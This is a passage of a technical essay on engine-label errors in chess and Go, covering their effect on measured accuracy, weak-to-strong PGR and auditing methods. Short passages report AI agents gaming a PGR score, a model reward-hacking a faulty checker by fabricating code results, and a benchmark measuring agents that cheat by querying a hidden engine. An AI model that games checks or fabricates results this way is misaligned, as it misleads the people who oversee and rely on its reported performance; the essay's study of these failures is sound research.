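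The formula for disagreement between two engines also applies when one engine labels pairs of equivalent positions, if it is equally accurate on both versions. Its label error rate is then at least half the fraction of pairs on which its labels differ. Shared errors are probably more common than with two different engines, because the same network evaluates both positions.

No one has measured what share of errors consistency checks catch. The rotated positions in Fluri and colleagues' experiment had eight pieces, and complete tablebases only cover up to seven. Repeating the experiment with six pieces would show which of two conflicting evaluations was wrong, and how often both were wrong.

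Two evaluations can also differ without predicting different results. Suppose that scores above 0.5 on Leela's scale count as wins, scores below −0.5 as losses and the rest as draws. Scores of 0.6 and 0.95 then both count as wins, although 0.45 and 0.55, which are closer together, get different labels. Only a gap above 1.0 always changes the label, and Fluri and colleagues found such gaps in fewer than one in 10,000 of the positions they tested with Leela. The percentages for smaller gaps are therefore not label error rates. To get a lower bound on the error rate, a researcher would have to convert each pair of evaluations into labels and count the pairs that differ.

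An engine that overrates every move in a position by the same amount gives a wrong evaluation, but its best-move label is unaffected. A tiny change in evaluation can also switch the label between two equally good moves, which the forum post about the research gives as a reason to compare evaluations instead of moves. The rook move that took Black's estimated chances from 68% to 0% was a real blunder, but for most of the evaluation gaps in these studies, there is no evidence that the engine would have played a worse move.

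## How wrong labels distort training and measured results

A system that trains on wrong engine labels can learn the engine's mistakes, and a test that uses them as its answer key marks some correct answers as wrong. Simple arithmetic gives the size of the effect on the test.

### Measured accuracy

Suppose every position has one of two labels, "win for White" or "not a win", and a fraction e of the labels is wrong. A system gives the correct value with probability s, and its errors are independent of the label errors. Its answer matches the label if both are right, with probability (1 − e)s, or if both are wrong, with probability e(1 − s). Adding these gives its measured accuracy:

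m = e + (1 − 2e)s

A perfect system (s = 1) scores only 1 − e, which is 95% if 5% of the labels are wrong. An exact copy of the engine has a true accuracy of 95% but scores 100%, because it repeats every error in the labels. A system that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, scores 92.3%, nearly eight points lower than the copy, even though it is more accurate than the engine that labelled the test.

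The copy's errors are obviously not independent of the labels. To allow for any amount of overlap, let c be the fraction of positions on which the system and the label are both wrong, as in the comparison of two engines. Then

m = s − e + 2c

Two equally accurate systems can differ in measured accuracy by up to twice the share of wrong labels, because one may repeat all of the engine's errors and the other none. If 1% of labels are wrong, a measured lead of more than two percentage points is real, apart from sampling error. A smaller lead could come entirely from one system repeating more of the engine's errors.

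### Performance gap recovered

The same arithmetic applies to experiments in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used such experiments at OpenAI to imitate a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct answers and used its predictions as labels for a larger model, the student. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers, and its accuracy served as the ceiling. Their main measure is the performance gap recovered:

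PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Each term is a test accuracy. PGR is 0 if the student does no better than its weak supervisor and 1 if it does as well as the ceiling model.

Chess puzzles from Lichess were one of the three tasks. The models came from the GPT-4 family and had seen chess games during their general training. The weak supervisors trained on 50,000 puzzles and labelled another 50,000 for the students. The test measured how often a model found the first move of 5,000 more. PGR was close to zero with the weakest supervisors and exceeded 0.40 when supervisor and student were close in size. For any given supervisor, it fell as the student grew, whereas on language tasks it generally rose. Training through two models of intermediate size, each labelling puzzles for the next, improved the chess results.

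Stockfish checks Lichess puzzle solutions, so the "correct" answers in this task are engine labels. If the label errors are independent of all three models' errors, PGR doesn't change. Because m is linear in s, every difference between two accuracies shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2e, which cancels because PGR is a ratio of two such differences.

Shared errors don't cancel. The next table is an illustration with invented accuracies and e = 5%:

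| | True accuracy | Measured, independent errors | Measured, ceiling copies all label errors | Measured, all three copy them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 70% | 68% | 68% | 75% |
| Student | 80% | 77% | 77% | 85% |
| Ceiling | 90% | 86% | 95% | 95% |
| PGR | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

In the fourth column, the ceiling model has trained on the engine's labels and learned all their errors, which adds nine points to its score. This lowers PGR from 0.50 to 0.33, so the student seems to have recovered a third of the gap when it has recovered half. In the last column, all three models share the errors and each gains five points, so PGR is correct again. The distortion therefore depends on how unequally the models share the engine's errors. PGR can also be too high. If the supervisor and student share all the errors and the ceiling model shares none, perhaps because it learned from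 a different engine, PGR is 0.91.

Label errors are unlikely to explain the very low PGR in the chess experiment. Even the extreme case in the table lowers it by only a third. Puzzles also normally have a single clear solution, which should keep e well below 5%.

PGR can also fall below 0, which means the student did worse than its teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), this happened on 11 of 19 kinds of corrupted image. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites theoretical work that attributes the remaining gap to the ceiling partly to students inheriting their teachers' systematic mistakes, and argues for trusting some weak labels more than others. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) explains that a student can overtake its teacher because the two models have learned different things, so a student with 60% accuracy can learn from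 a teacher with 70% and reach 75%.

PGR has also become a target to optimise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two of the AI company's researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 on a chat dataset in seven days, and that copies of its model Claude then raised it to 0.97 in five more. It also reports that the agents sometimes gamed the score in unexpected ways. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gain disappeared in production. Wrong labels may have played no part in this. But a search that keeps whatever raises a score will also keep methods that reproduce errors in the answer key, so a small label error rate matters more once people optimise the score.

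### Errors gather in hard positions

The error rate can be much higher among the positions that matter most than it is overall. If all the wrong labels are in the hardest tenth of the positions, an overall error rate of 1% means a rate of 10% in that tenth.

Engine labels are likely to be least reliable in the positions that best separate strong systems. Search corrects most errors that a few plies of calculation can expose, so the remaining errors tend to lie in long wins, fortresses and other positions that the engine evaluates badly. Strong systems all get the easy positions right, so the hard ones determine which system scores higher.

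Suppose two systems are right on all the easy positions, and 10% of the labels in the hardest tenth of the test are wrong. System A is right on 95% of the hard positions, and its errors are independent of the label errors. System B copies the engine that supplied the labels, so it is right on 90%. Over the whole test, A's true accuracy is 99.5% and B's is 99.0%, but A's measured accuracy is 98.6% and B's is 100%. An overall label error rate of 1% therefore reverses their ranking.

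Difficulty also causes otherwise unrelated systems to be wrong on the same positions. Suppose a tenth of positions are hard, and the engine is wrong on 10% of these while another system is wrong on half, with neither wrong on any other positions. If their errors are independent within the hard tenth, both are wrong on 0.5% of all positions. Multiplying their overall error rates, 1% and 5%, would predict only 0.05%.

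*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic answer-checkers for language models, cites one checker whose errors were heavily concentrated in hard problems. The checker wrongly rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of its problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. An engine's figures will differ, but in the endgame tests, too, most of the errors that survived search occurred at high decision depths.

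Leaving hard positions out of the training set would avoid their bad labels, but the student would then have to generalise from easy positions to hard ones. Burns and colleagues tested this kind of generalisation on chess puzzles with correct answers. Models trained only on easy puzzles, with rating limits between 800 and 1300, improved on the average puzzle. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did no better than the same models without puzzle training, and sometimes slightly worse.

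### Several good moves, one label

A correct move can also fail to match a best-move label. If two moves both preserve the exact value, the dataset usually stores only one, and a student that picks the other gets no credit.

The chess network that Mészáros and colleagues trained on ChessBench shows how strongly the number of acceptable moves affects its score. The table gives the percentage of positions in which its move was among Stockfish 17's best one, three or ten:

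| Positions | Best move | Best three | Best ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichess puzzles | 70.5 | 87.2 | 96.9 |
| Ordinary test positions | 56.3 | 79.5 | 94.2 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 22.7 | 52.2 | 88.8 |

Chess960 starting positions offer many reasonable first moves, so the network's 22.7% match rate there doesn't mean the rest of its moves were bad. These positions were also unlike anything in its training, which probably lowered the score. On ordinary positions, Stockfish 17 matched only 63% of the stored labels in a small sample, so the network's 56.3% may be close to what a very strong player would get.

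Accepting any of the engine's ten best moves is too lenient. With 30 legal moves, a random choice would pass a third of the time, and if only one move wins, the other nine accepted moves are mistakes. A fairer rule accepts every move whose evaluation is within a small margin of the best, although the result then depends on the engine's evaluations as well as its choice of move.

When several moves are equally good, a player can also score higher by imitating the engine, even if neither makes a mistake. A perfect player that picks among those moves at random will miss some of the labels, while one that has learned the engine's preferences will match them all. The extra points distort a PGR calculation just as shared errors do.

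Mathematics datasets have the same problem. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined a set of supposedly wrong answers that earlier researchers had used to test whether language models can learn from bad labels. At least 16.4% of the answers were correct. Some had been marked wrong because the key listed only one of several valid answers, and others because the checking program failed to recognise an equivalent form. These correct answers partly explain the earlier finding that wrong labels did little harm.

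Many researchers avoid ties by keeping only positions in which the engine clearly prefers one move. Lichess puzzles follow this rule: apart from checkmates, any other move must make the position considerably worse. But "clearly" is the engine's own judgement. If r is the share of all positions that pass the filter and r_w is the share of wrongly labelled ones that pass, the error rate after filtering is

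e · r_w / r

Suppose 100 of 10,000 labels are wrong and the filter keeps 3,000 positions. If 15 of the wrong labels pass, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.5%. If 60 pass, it rises to 2%. The error rate is more likely to fall for short tactics, where a slightly longer search usually confirms the answer, but it can rise for positions that the engine evaluates wrongly with high confidence.

Filtering also removes positions where a student could find a better move than the engine. If the engine misses the only winning move and rates several others as about equal, the filter excludes the position from the test.

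Burns and colleagues tried a related filter on training labels, keeping only those the weak supervisor was most confident about. In both chess and language tasks, the filter helped when about 60% of the labels were right and stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. Engine labels are normally far more accurate than that before any filtering.

### Random and systematic errors in training

In training, the pattern of label errors matters at least as much as their number. As with flawed self-play results, a network can average out random errors and become more accurate than its labels, but it learns errors that consistently affect one kind of position. If the engine always misjudges a particular fortress, for example, adding more examples of it only makes the network more confident in the wrong result.

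Burns and colleagues compared errors a student can reproduce with random errors, at equal label accuracy. They trained simple student classifiers on a language model's internal representation of science questions. One set of labels came from a classifier that used only some of the student's input features, so the student could reproduce its errors exactly. The student hardly improved on these labels. For the other set, they flipped correct labels at random until the accuracy was the same, and the student did substantially better than its labels. In a more extreme test, they made copying trivial by writing the weak supervisor's answer into every question. The performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

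*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) found that image classifiers tolerate even patterned errors as long as the correct label remains the most common one, even if only by a small margin. An engine's labels easily meet this condition overall, but not within a kind of position that the engine nearly always gets wrong.

In a more recent experiment, Khan and Misri (2026, *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*) measured how much wrong labels harm a model. They fine-tuned a network of 395 million parameters to choose among named options, such as which department should handle a customer's message. A language model had written and labelled the 2,818 training examples. They replaced some of these labels with wrong ones and tested each resulting network on 1,065 examples whose labels they left unchanged. With random errors, the replacement could be any other option.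 With systematic errors, it was always the option that earlier models had most often confused with the original one.

| Labels replaced | Type of error | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Random | −0.2 |
| 20% | Random | −3.4 |
| 40% | Random | −8.7 |
| 20% | Systematic | −7.4 |

The network scored 86.9% with the original labels. Systematic errors lowered the score more than twice as much as random errors at the same rate, and nearly as much as random errors at twice the rate. But each row comes from a single training run, and the 10% result is compatible with a loss of up to 1.7 points. Khan and Misri also used the test examples to identify the options the models confused, which may exaggerate the harm from systematic errors. In the 2017 study, the results for confusable and arbitrary wrong labels differed little on images of handwritten digits, so the size of the effect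 evidently depends on the task.

Consistency may matter even when the false answer is no more common than the true one. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) gave language models each mathematical problem twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

Krestnikov's largest model in this set, with 86 million parameters, assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution when the errors were random. When all the errors followed one false rule, it assigned 48.8%, about what it would by reproducing the training data without preferring either answer. Smaller models showed no preference in either case. Training did favor the correct solution over one other false rule, which corrupted only a single step.

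*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) analyzes mathematically what a student inherits from its supervisor, for squared error and students that fit a linear model to fixed features. Such a student learns in full the part of its supervisor's error that its features can express, and filters out the rest. In one example, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but their students have errors of 3 and 6. By analogy, a chess network without search might fail to reproduce an engine error caused by an accident of move ordering, yet readily learn to overvalue extra material in a fortress. Real chess networks are not linear, so this is only a plausible extension of the result.

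Reinforcement learning adds another danger, because the student's behaviour determines which answers the labeller judges. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained language models on sums with a deliberately faulty checker. Random errors mostly slowed learning. But when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", a model learned to write code it couldn't run and make up the result. Gupta and Joshi give its final accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for training with a correct checker. The initial error rate did not predict such failures, because a rare error became common once the model learned to trigger it.

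A chess student rewarded using Stockfish's evaluations could similarly learn to aim for drawn fortresses that Stockfish scores as wins. A student trained on a fixed set of labels can copy such errors but can't discover others during training.

### Training on labels of different quality

The most direct test for chess would be to train identical networks on the same positions using labels from searches of different lengths, and compare their moves with a tablebase. Two existing experiments come fairly close to this.

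*CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess model that follows written instructions about style of play. A large language model wrote descriptions of games, and a smaller one learned to write them too. About 4.5% of the larger model's sets of descriptions contained a contradiction, and so did about the same share of the smaller model's. When the smaller model trained only on the 2.4 million sets without contradictions, it produced few of them. The labels in this case were a language model's descriptions, not an engine's verdicts.

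In the other experiment, Kong and colleagues gave AlphaZero-style agents the solver's best moves as an extra training signal. On the 9×10 Chomp board, the share of correct moves in full games rose from 60.9% to 94.8%. Exact labels evidently help, but the agents also kept their self-play targets, so the comparison doesn't show how much a given rate of wrong labels would harm play.

### When a small error rate hardly matters

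Most of this matters little for a student far weaker than the engine. If 1% of the labels are wrong and the errors are independent, a student with a true accuracy of 60% scores 59.8%. On a test of 5,000 positions, the size that Burns and colleagues used, the standard error is 0.7 points, so better labels would make no visible difference. The student also has far more to learn from the 99% of labels that are right.

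The label errors begin to matter when they make up a noticeable part of the student's measured error rate. Independent label errors raise that rate from 1 − s to 1 − m. This table gives the true accuracy at which they raise it by a tenth, and the accuracy at which they double it:

| Label error rate e | Measured errors up by a tenth | Measured errors doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
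| 1% | 91.7% | 99.0% |
| 5% | 75.0% | 95.5% |
| 10% | 66.7% | 91.7% |

With 1% label errors, the effect becomes noticeable at an accuracy of about 92%, and at 99% half of the student's apparent mistakes are errors in the labels. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports a similar effect in research on word meanings, where errors in the test labels largely determine the ranking of systems once their accuracy passes 90%. Correcting the labels raised the scores of the best language models by ten points, but it raised the scores of older systems, which had stayed at 79% to 83% for a decade, by barely one point.

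The older systems improved by several points when the researchers corrected their training labels. Errors in training data can therefore lower a student's accuracy even when the student is too weak for errors in the test to matter.

The value of e should also be the label error rate for the positions in the test. In the earlier example, 1% of the dataset's labels were wrong overall, but 10% were wrong in its hardest tenth. If a student were tested only on those positions, it would need only 67% accuracy for the label errors to raise its measured error rate by a tenth.

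## Auditing engine labels when no human can judge them

Measuring the error rate is hard because, in most label sets, only some positions have exact answers. An auditor can start with those positions and use sampling and statistics to learn something about the rest, but every step adds an assumption.

### Extrapolating from solved positions

The auditor first takes the positions that a tablebase or an exact solver can settle, sorts them by type and counts the wrong labels in each type. In chess, the types might depend on the pieces left and on whether the engine reports a forced mate. If f_t is the share of type t in the whole label set and e_t is its error rate, then

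e = Σ_t f_t · e_t

The auditor can easily count the shares, but has to assume that an unsolved type has an error rate similar to that of some solved type.

The error rate on solved positions will underestimate the rate on unsolved ones if the unsolved ones need more calculation, and overestimate it if the solved ones are unusual positions that were rare in the engine's training. If the engine looked up tablebase results while labelling, it will show no errors in solved positions, and the auditor will learn nothing about the others.

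One way to test the method is to pretend that the five-piece answers are unknown and predict them from endings with three and four pieces. These are the error rates, in per cent, that Haque and colleagues measured for Leela's strong network:

| Search | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0092 | 0.2306 | 1.8573 |
| 400 simulations | 0 | 0.0034 | 0.0857 |
| 1,600 simulations | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0278 |

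Without search, the error rate rose 25-fold from three pieces to four. Another 25-fold rise would give 5.8% for five pieces, about three times the true figure. With 1,600 simulations, the engine made no mistakes with three pieces, so there is no trend to extend. Using the four-piece rate for five pieces would give a prediction about 65 times too low.

Basing the second prediction on more similar endings makes it less accurate. A capture can turn the five-piece ending, queen and rook against queen, into queen against queen or queen against rook. In those two endings the engine made 7 mistakes in 3.6 million positions at 1,600 simulations, or 0.0002%. The five-piece rate was about 140 times as high. In most of the four-piece endings the engine also made mistakes more often in winning positions than in drawn ones, but in the five-piece ending it made them more often in draws.

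A single hard ending is a harsh test. A fairer test would cover dozens of endings, with the predictions written down before anyone looks up the answers, and then move on to endings with six and seven pieces and to the eight-piece tables that Lichess has put online. This needn't take much computing time. Haque's run on two million queen-against-queen positions took 30 days with all four search settings running at once, so 3,000 positions would take about an hour. If the predictions are often wrong by a factor of ten, an estimate for middlegames should have at least that much uncertainty.

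The errors that remain after search tend to have a high decision depth, but decision depth comes from the tablebase, so nobody can calculate it for a middlegame. The predictions would have to use features visible in an unsolved position, such as the material or how often the best move changes during the search.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the auditor draws n positions at random, checks each one exactly and finds no wrong labels. If the true error rate is e, the chance of this happening is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for e gives approximately

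e = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who report an operation with no complications so far, provided that n is above 30. For engine labels, 3,000 clean checks put the error rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, and 30,000 put it below 0.01%. A single error among the 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16%.

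A limit of 0.1% still allows 530,000 wrong labels in a dataset the size of ChessBench. The limit also applies only to the population that the auditor sampled. Finding no errors in 3,000 endgames doesn't establish the error rate in openings, and a type of position that occurs once in every 10,000 positions will probably not appear in a sample of that size. Measuring the error rate for large rings in Go therefore requires a separate sample of large rings.

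The draws must also be independent. Positions from one game resemble each other, so an engine that misjudges one may misjudge its neighbours too. If m is the number of positions from each game and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same game, the sample is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent positions. With 100 positions from each of 30 games and a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 checks are worth about 275, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 1.1%.

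Finally, the checks must be exact. A check that catches only half of the wrong labels doubles the upper limit on the error rate. Nobody knows what share of errors consistency checks catch, so a clean result from them sets no limit.

### Capture and recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of animals in an area by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes how the same calculation works for defects found by two inspectors, provided that someone records how many defects both found. For engine labels, a consistency check and a long search by an engine of a different design could serve as the two inspectors. Each would flag suspect labels, and the auditor would then have to confirm which are wrong.

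Suppose the first detector finds 60 wrong labels and the second finds 40, with 12 in common. The second detector found 12 of the first one's 60, or 20%. If the two work independently, it also found 20% of all the wrong labels, so its 40 finds imply a total of 200:

N = 60 × 40 / 12 = 200

Together the detectors found 60 + 40 − 12 = 88, which leaves 112 hidden. The estimated total has a standard error of about 40 from chance alone, because it depends on only 12 shared finds.

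Independence is the weak point. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that in disease surveillance, two lists often tend to include the same people. Error detectors probably behave in the same way, since some errors are easier to find than others. Imagine 100 obvious errors and 400 subtle ones:

| | Errors | First detector | Second detector | Both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
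| Obvious | 100 | 50 | 30 | 15 | 100 |
| Subtle | 400 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 400 |
| Counted together | 500 | 70 | 50 | 16 | 219 |

Within each group, the detectors are independent and the estimate is right. Pooling the groups gives an estimate of less than half the true number of errors. *drpop* (2021), a program for such estimates, therefore assumes independence only among cases with similar recorded features. That would help here if the auditor could tell obvious errors from subtle ones beforehand, but the estimate for the subtle group would still depend on a single error found by both detectors.

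The bias can also go the other way. If one detector works best in endgames and the other in openings, their overlap is too small and the estimated total is too high.

Errors that neither detector can detect do not affect the counts. If the label set also contained 1,000 drawn fortresses mislabelled as wins that neither detector flags, the counts would still be 60, 40 and 12, and the estimate would still be 200, although 1,200 labels would be wrong.

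Adding a third detector helps with some kinds of dependence. There are then eight possible combinations of found and missed, and, as *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) explains, one of them is always unobservable: the cases that every detector missed. Let n₁₁₀ be the number of errors that the first two detectors found and the third missed, and so on. A common estimate of the number that all three missed is

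n₀₀₀ = (n₁₁₁ · n₁₀₀ · n₀₁₀ · n₀₀₁) / (n₁₁₀ · n₁₀₁ · n₀₁₁)

Any two detectors may now tend to find the same errors, as long as that tendency is equally strong among the errors the third detector found and those it missed. The algebra in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) shows that this assumption puts no restriction on the observed counts, so we cannot use them to test it.

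Tablebases allow a partial test. An auditor could run the detectors on engine labels for solved positions, where the total number of errors is known, and compare the estimate with that total. A large shortfall would be good reason to distrust the estimate for middlegames, though a small one wouldn't rule out a blind spot that only matters with more pieces on the board.

### Reliability from agreement alone

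If three or more engines label the same positions, an auditor can estimate how reliable each one is without exact answers. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for patient records, where observers may record different answers and nobody knows the true one.

The calculation can start by treating the majority's label as correct and counting how often each engine departs from it. Those counts give a first estimate of each engine's error rates. The next step uses these rates to recalculate the probability of each possible value for every position, with more weight on the engines that seem reliable:

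P(c | k₁, …, k_J) ∝ p_c · π₁(k₁ | c) · … · π_J(k_J | c)

Here c is a possible exact value, p_c is how common that value is, and π_j(k_j | c) is the probability that engine j gives the label k_j when the exact value is c. The new probabilities give better estimates of the error rates, and the two steps alternate until the numbers stop changing.

A simpler case shows why agreement contains this information. Suppose there are two labels, "win for White" and "not a win", and each engine is equally likely to be wrong on either kind of position. If d₁₂ is the rate at which engines 1 and 2 disagree, then

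1 − 2e₁ = √( (1 − 2d₁₂)(1 − 2d₁₃) / (1 − 2d₂₃) )

If three engines had error rates of 2%, 3% and 5%, the first and second would disagree on 4.88% of positions, the first and third on 6.8%, and the second and third on 7.7%. With these three disagreement rates, the formula gives exactly 2% as the first engine's error rate.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the engines' errors are independent once the exact value is fixed, an assumption that *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) states explicitly. Shared errors violate this assumption. Suppose the same three engines are also all wrong on a further 5% of positions, perhaps because they all misjudge fortresses. The first engine's true error rate is now 6.9%, but the formula gives 1.9%, slightly lower than before, because the engines always agree on those positions.

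When only two of the three engines share their errors, the formula can rank the most accurate engine last. Suppose engines 1 and 2 are closely related and both wrong on the same 5% of positions, while engine 3 is wrong on an independent 2%. Engines 1 and 2 never disagree with each other, and each disagrees with engine 3 on 6.8% of positions. The formula therefore gives engines 1 and 2 an error rate of 0% and engine 3 an error rate of 6.8%. Leela networks from separate training runs chose the same move far more often than Leela and Stockfish did, so an auditor who used two Leela networks and one Stockfish could easily run into this problem.

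Panels of language models that grade text show how large the problem of shared errors can get. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The formula for positions from the same game also applies here, with models in place of positions. It gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), so the nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

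The nine models all gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and that answer was wrong on 9.1% of them. If the models' errors had been independent, it would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Dawid and Skene's method got 70.7% of the items right and a simple majority vote got 72.0%, although the method did slightly better than the vote on another dataset. Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for chess engines, though it would be easy to measure with tablebase positions.

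*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) presents a more recent method designed for small samples. On a five-point scale, Dawid and Skene's method must estimate 25 error probabilities for each judge, whereas Ahn's model describes each judge with five numbers. The two methods matched human ratings equally well on 1,600 news summaries, but Ahn's did better with only 50. This advantage matters less for engine datasets, which usually have enough positions. Ahn's model also treats the judges' errors as independent.

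*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) addresses shared errors by treating each judge's score as a mixture of the true quality and other influences that affect several judges at once, such as a preference for long answers. The method separates these influences by looking at which judges' scores move together, and it reduced errors by up to 26.8% across 12 benchmarks. By default, it assumes that the strongest influence the judges share is the true quality. Where that seems doubtful, a few items with known answers can settle which influence to use. For chess engines, those items could be tablebase positions.

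One version of the method also needs three groups of judges whose errors are independent once quality and shared influences are accounted for. Such groups may be hard to find in Go, where several engines share the weakness in handling large cyclic groups. If every engine makes an error to the same degree, comparing their judgments cannot reveal it.

An auditor can also avoid assuming independence. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) describes a method for finding every set of error rates logically consistent with the judges' answers, including sets with correlated errors, but the resulting range can be wide. If two engines disagree on 4% of positions, their average error rate could be anywhere from 2% (the minimum from the disagreement formula) to 98% (if both are wrong wherever they agree). Only outside evidence, such as tablebase results, can lower the upper end.

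### Repairing the labels

The obvious repair is to search contested positions for longer, but finding them requires a second evaluation of every position. ChessBench's labels took 8,864 days of computing, and a second pass of the same length would double that time. If 4% of the positions were contested, searching those for 20 times as long as the first pass did would add about 7,100 days.

This would correct many tactical errors, but not those where both searches made the same mistake. Further search can also introduce errors, as in the five-piece position where it made Leela switch away from a winning move. The repaired dataset would also mix evaluations from two depths, so a fixed threshold for a win would not mean the same thing for every position.

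Softening a doubtful label means storing a probability instead of a verdict. Suppose the engines with error rates of 2% and 3% call a position a win and the engine with a 5% error rate does not. If wins and other results are equally common and the errors are independent, the probability of a win is 98.8%. If the second engine just repeats the first, the probability is 72%. The accuracy of a soft label therefore depends on how well the auditor knows which errors the engines share. Softening also weakens correct labels, mostly in hard positions, where a student has the most to learn from a definite answer.

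Dropping contested positions takes less work, but it makes the dataset easier. In Kohli's experiment, the panel's majority was right on 90.9% of the unanimous items and 63.1% of the others. Suppose a chess test has 9,000 easy positions and 1,000 hard ones, and a student gets 99% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right, for an overall score of 95.1%. If the auditor drops 100 easy positions and 600 hard ones, the student's score rises to 97.3% although its play is unchanged. Giving the remaining hard positions more weight would restore the original balance, but they are probably the easiest of the hard ones. Anyone who publishes such a test should at least say how many positions of each type they removed.

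Keeping only positions that a solver can fully solve removes all label errors except those caused by bugs. It also biases the sample the most, because it leaves only chess positions with seven pieces or fewer, Go endgames with settled walls, and middlegames with a short forced mate. An experiment on how students learn from flawed teachers could use chess endgames or Connect Four without losing much, but a test of general chess strength could not be limited to such positions.

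### CheatBench

One example of current practice is *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, September 2026), a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat when honest work is difficult. In the board-game tasks, an agent starts from a favourable position in chess or Go and has to beat an opponent that is really Stockfish or KataGo. The agent can read files that reveal the address of an engine that would suggest moves, and asking that engine for help counts as cheating.

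The chess tasks use 30 hard puzzles and the Go tasks use 20 full-board positions. The team checked the Go positions by repeated engine searches and by replaying reference moves, but they state that this is "not a proof of unique winning play". They also fixed the version of KataGo and its network so other researchers can repeat the games.

Repeated searches guard against a verdict that changes from run to run, but give little protection against an error in the network itself. The benchmark needs positions that an agent can win honestly, and the replays are better evidence of that. An agent wins at Go only if KataGo resigns, and the agent may play at most eight moves per game. If the reference moves make KataGo resign within that limit, an honest win is possible in practice, whatever the position's exact value.

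A wrong verdict would therefore have a limited effect on this benchmark's results. The score records whether the agent cheated, and board-game cheating rates ranged from 0% to 100% across nine agents. A few faulty positions couldn't produce that spread. The same 20 positions would be riskier as a test of Go skill, because if the searches missed a second winning move, an agent that played it would be marked wrong. Exact solutions for all 20 would show whether any of the benchmark's verdicts are wrong. If none were, the error rate for other positions chosen in the same way would still only be known to be probably below 14%.

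### What people can still check

People cannot judge most engine verdicts, but they can often follow a refutation they would never have found. For example, in the pawn ending where Leela chose Kb3 instead of the winning d4, a club player who is shown the winning line can see that it works, and can try other defences for Black while an engine plays White. Fluri and colleagues also describe some of the contradictions they found in Leela and Stockfish as blunders that a chess novice could recognise.

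This makes people useful for confirming suspect labels, a step that capture and recapture requires. An engine or an adversary proposes the refutation, and the person tests replies until the result is plain, such as a checkmate, a captured ring or an attacker who can't break through. The person doesn't have to trust the engine that supplies the moves, because they can judge the final position themselves.

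The procedure works much better for exposing wrong labels than for confirming right ones. A verdict that nobody can refute may be correct, or its refutation may be too long to find or follow. Nobody could use this procedure to check a win that takes hundreds of moves, so the confirmed errors will mostly be those with short refutations, and counting them will underestimate the total.

People may also help choose which positions to check, as Thomas Redecker did for the specially trained KataGo. His judgement was weaker than the engine's in nearly every position, but he did not share all of its blind spots.
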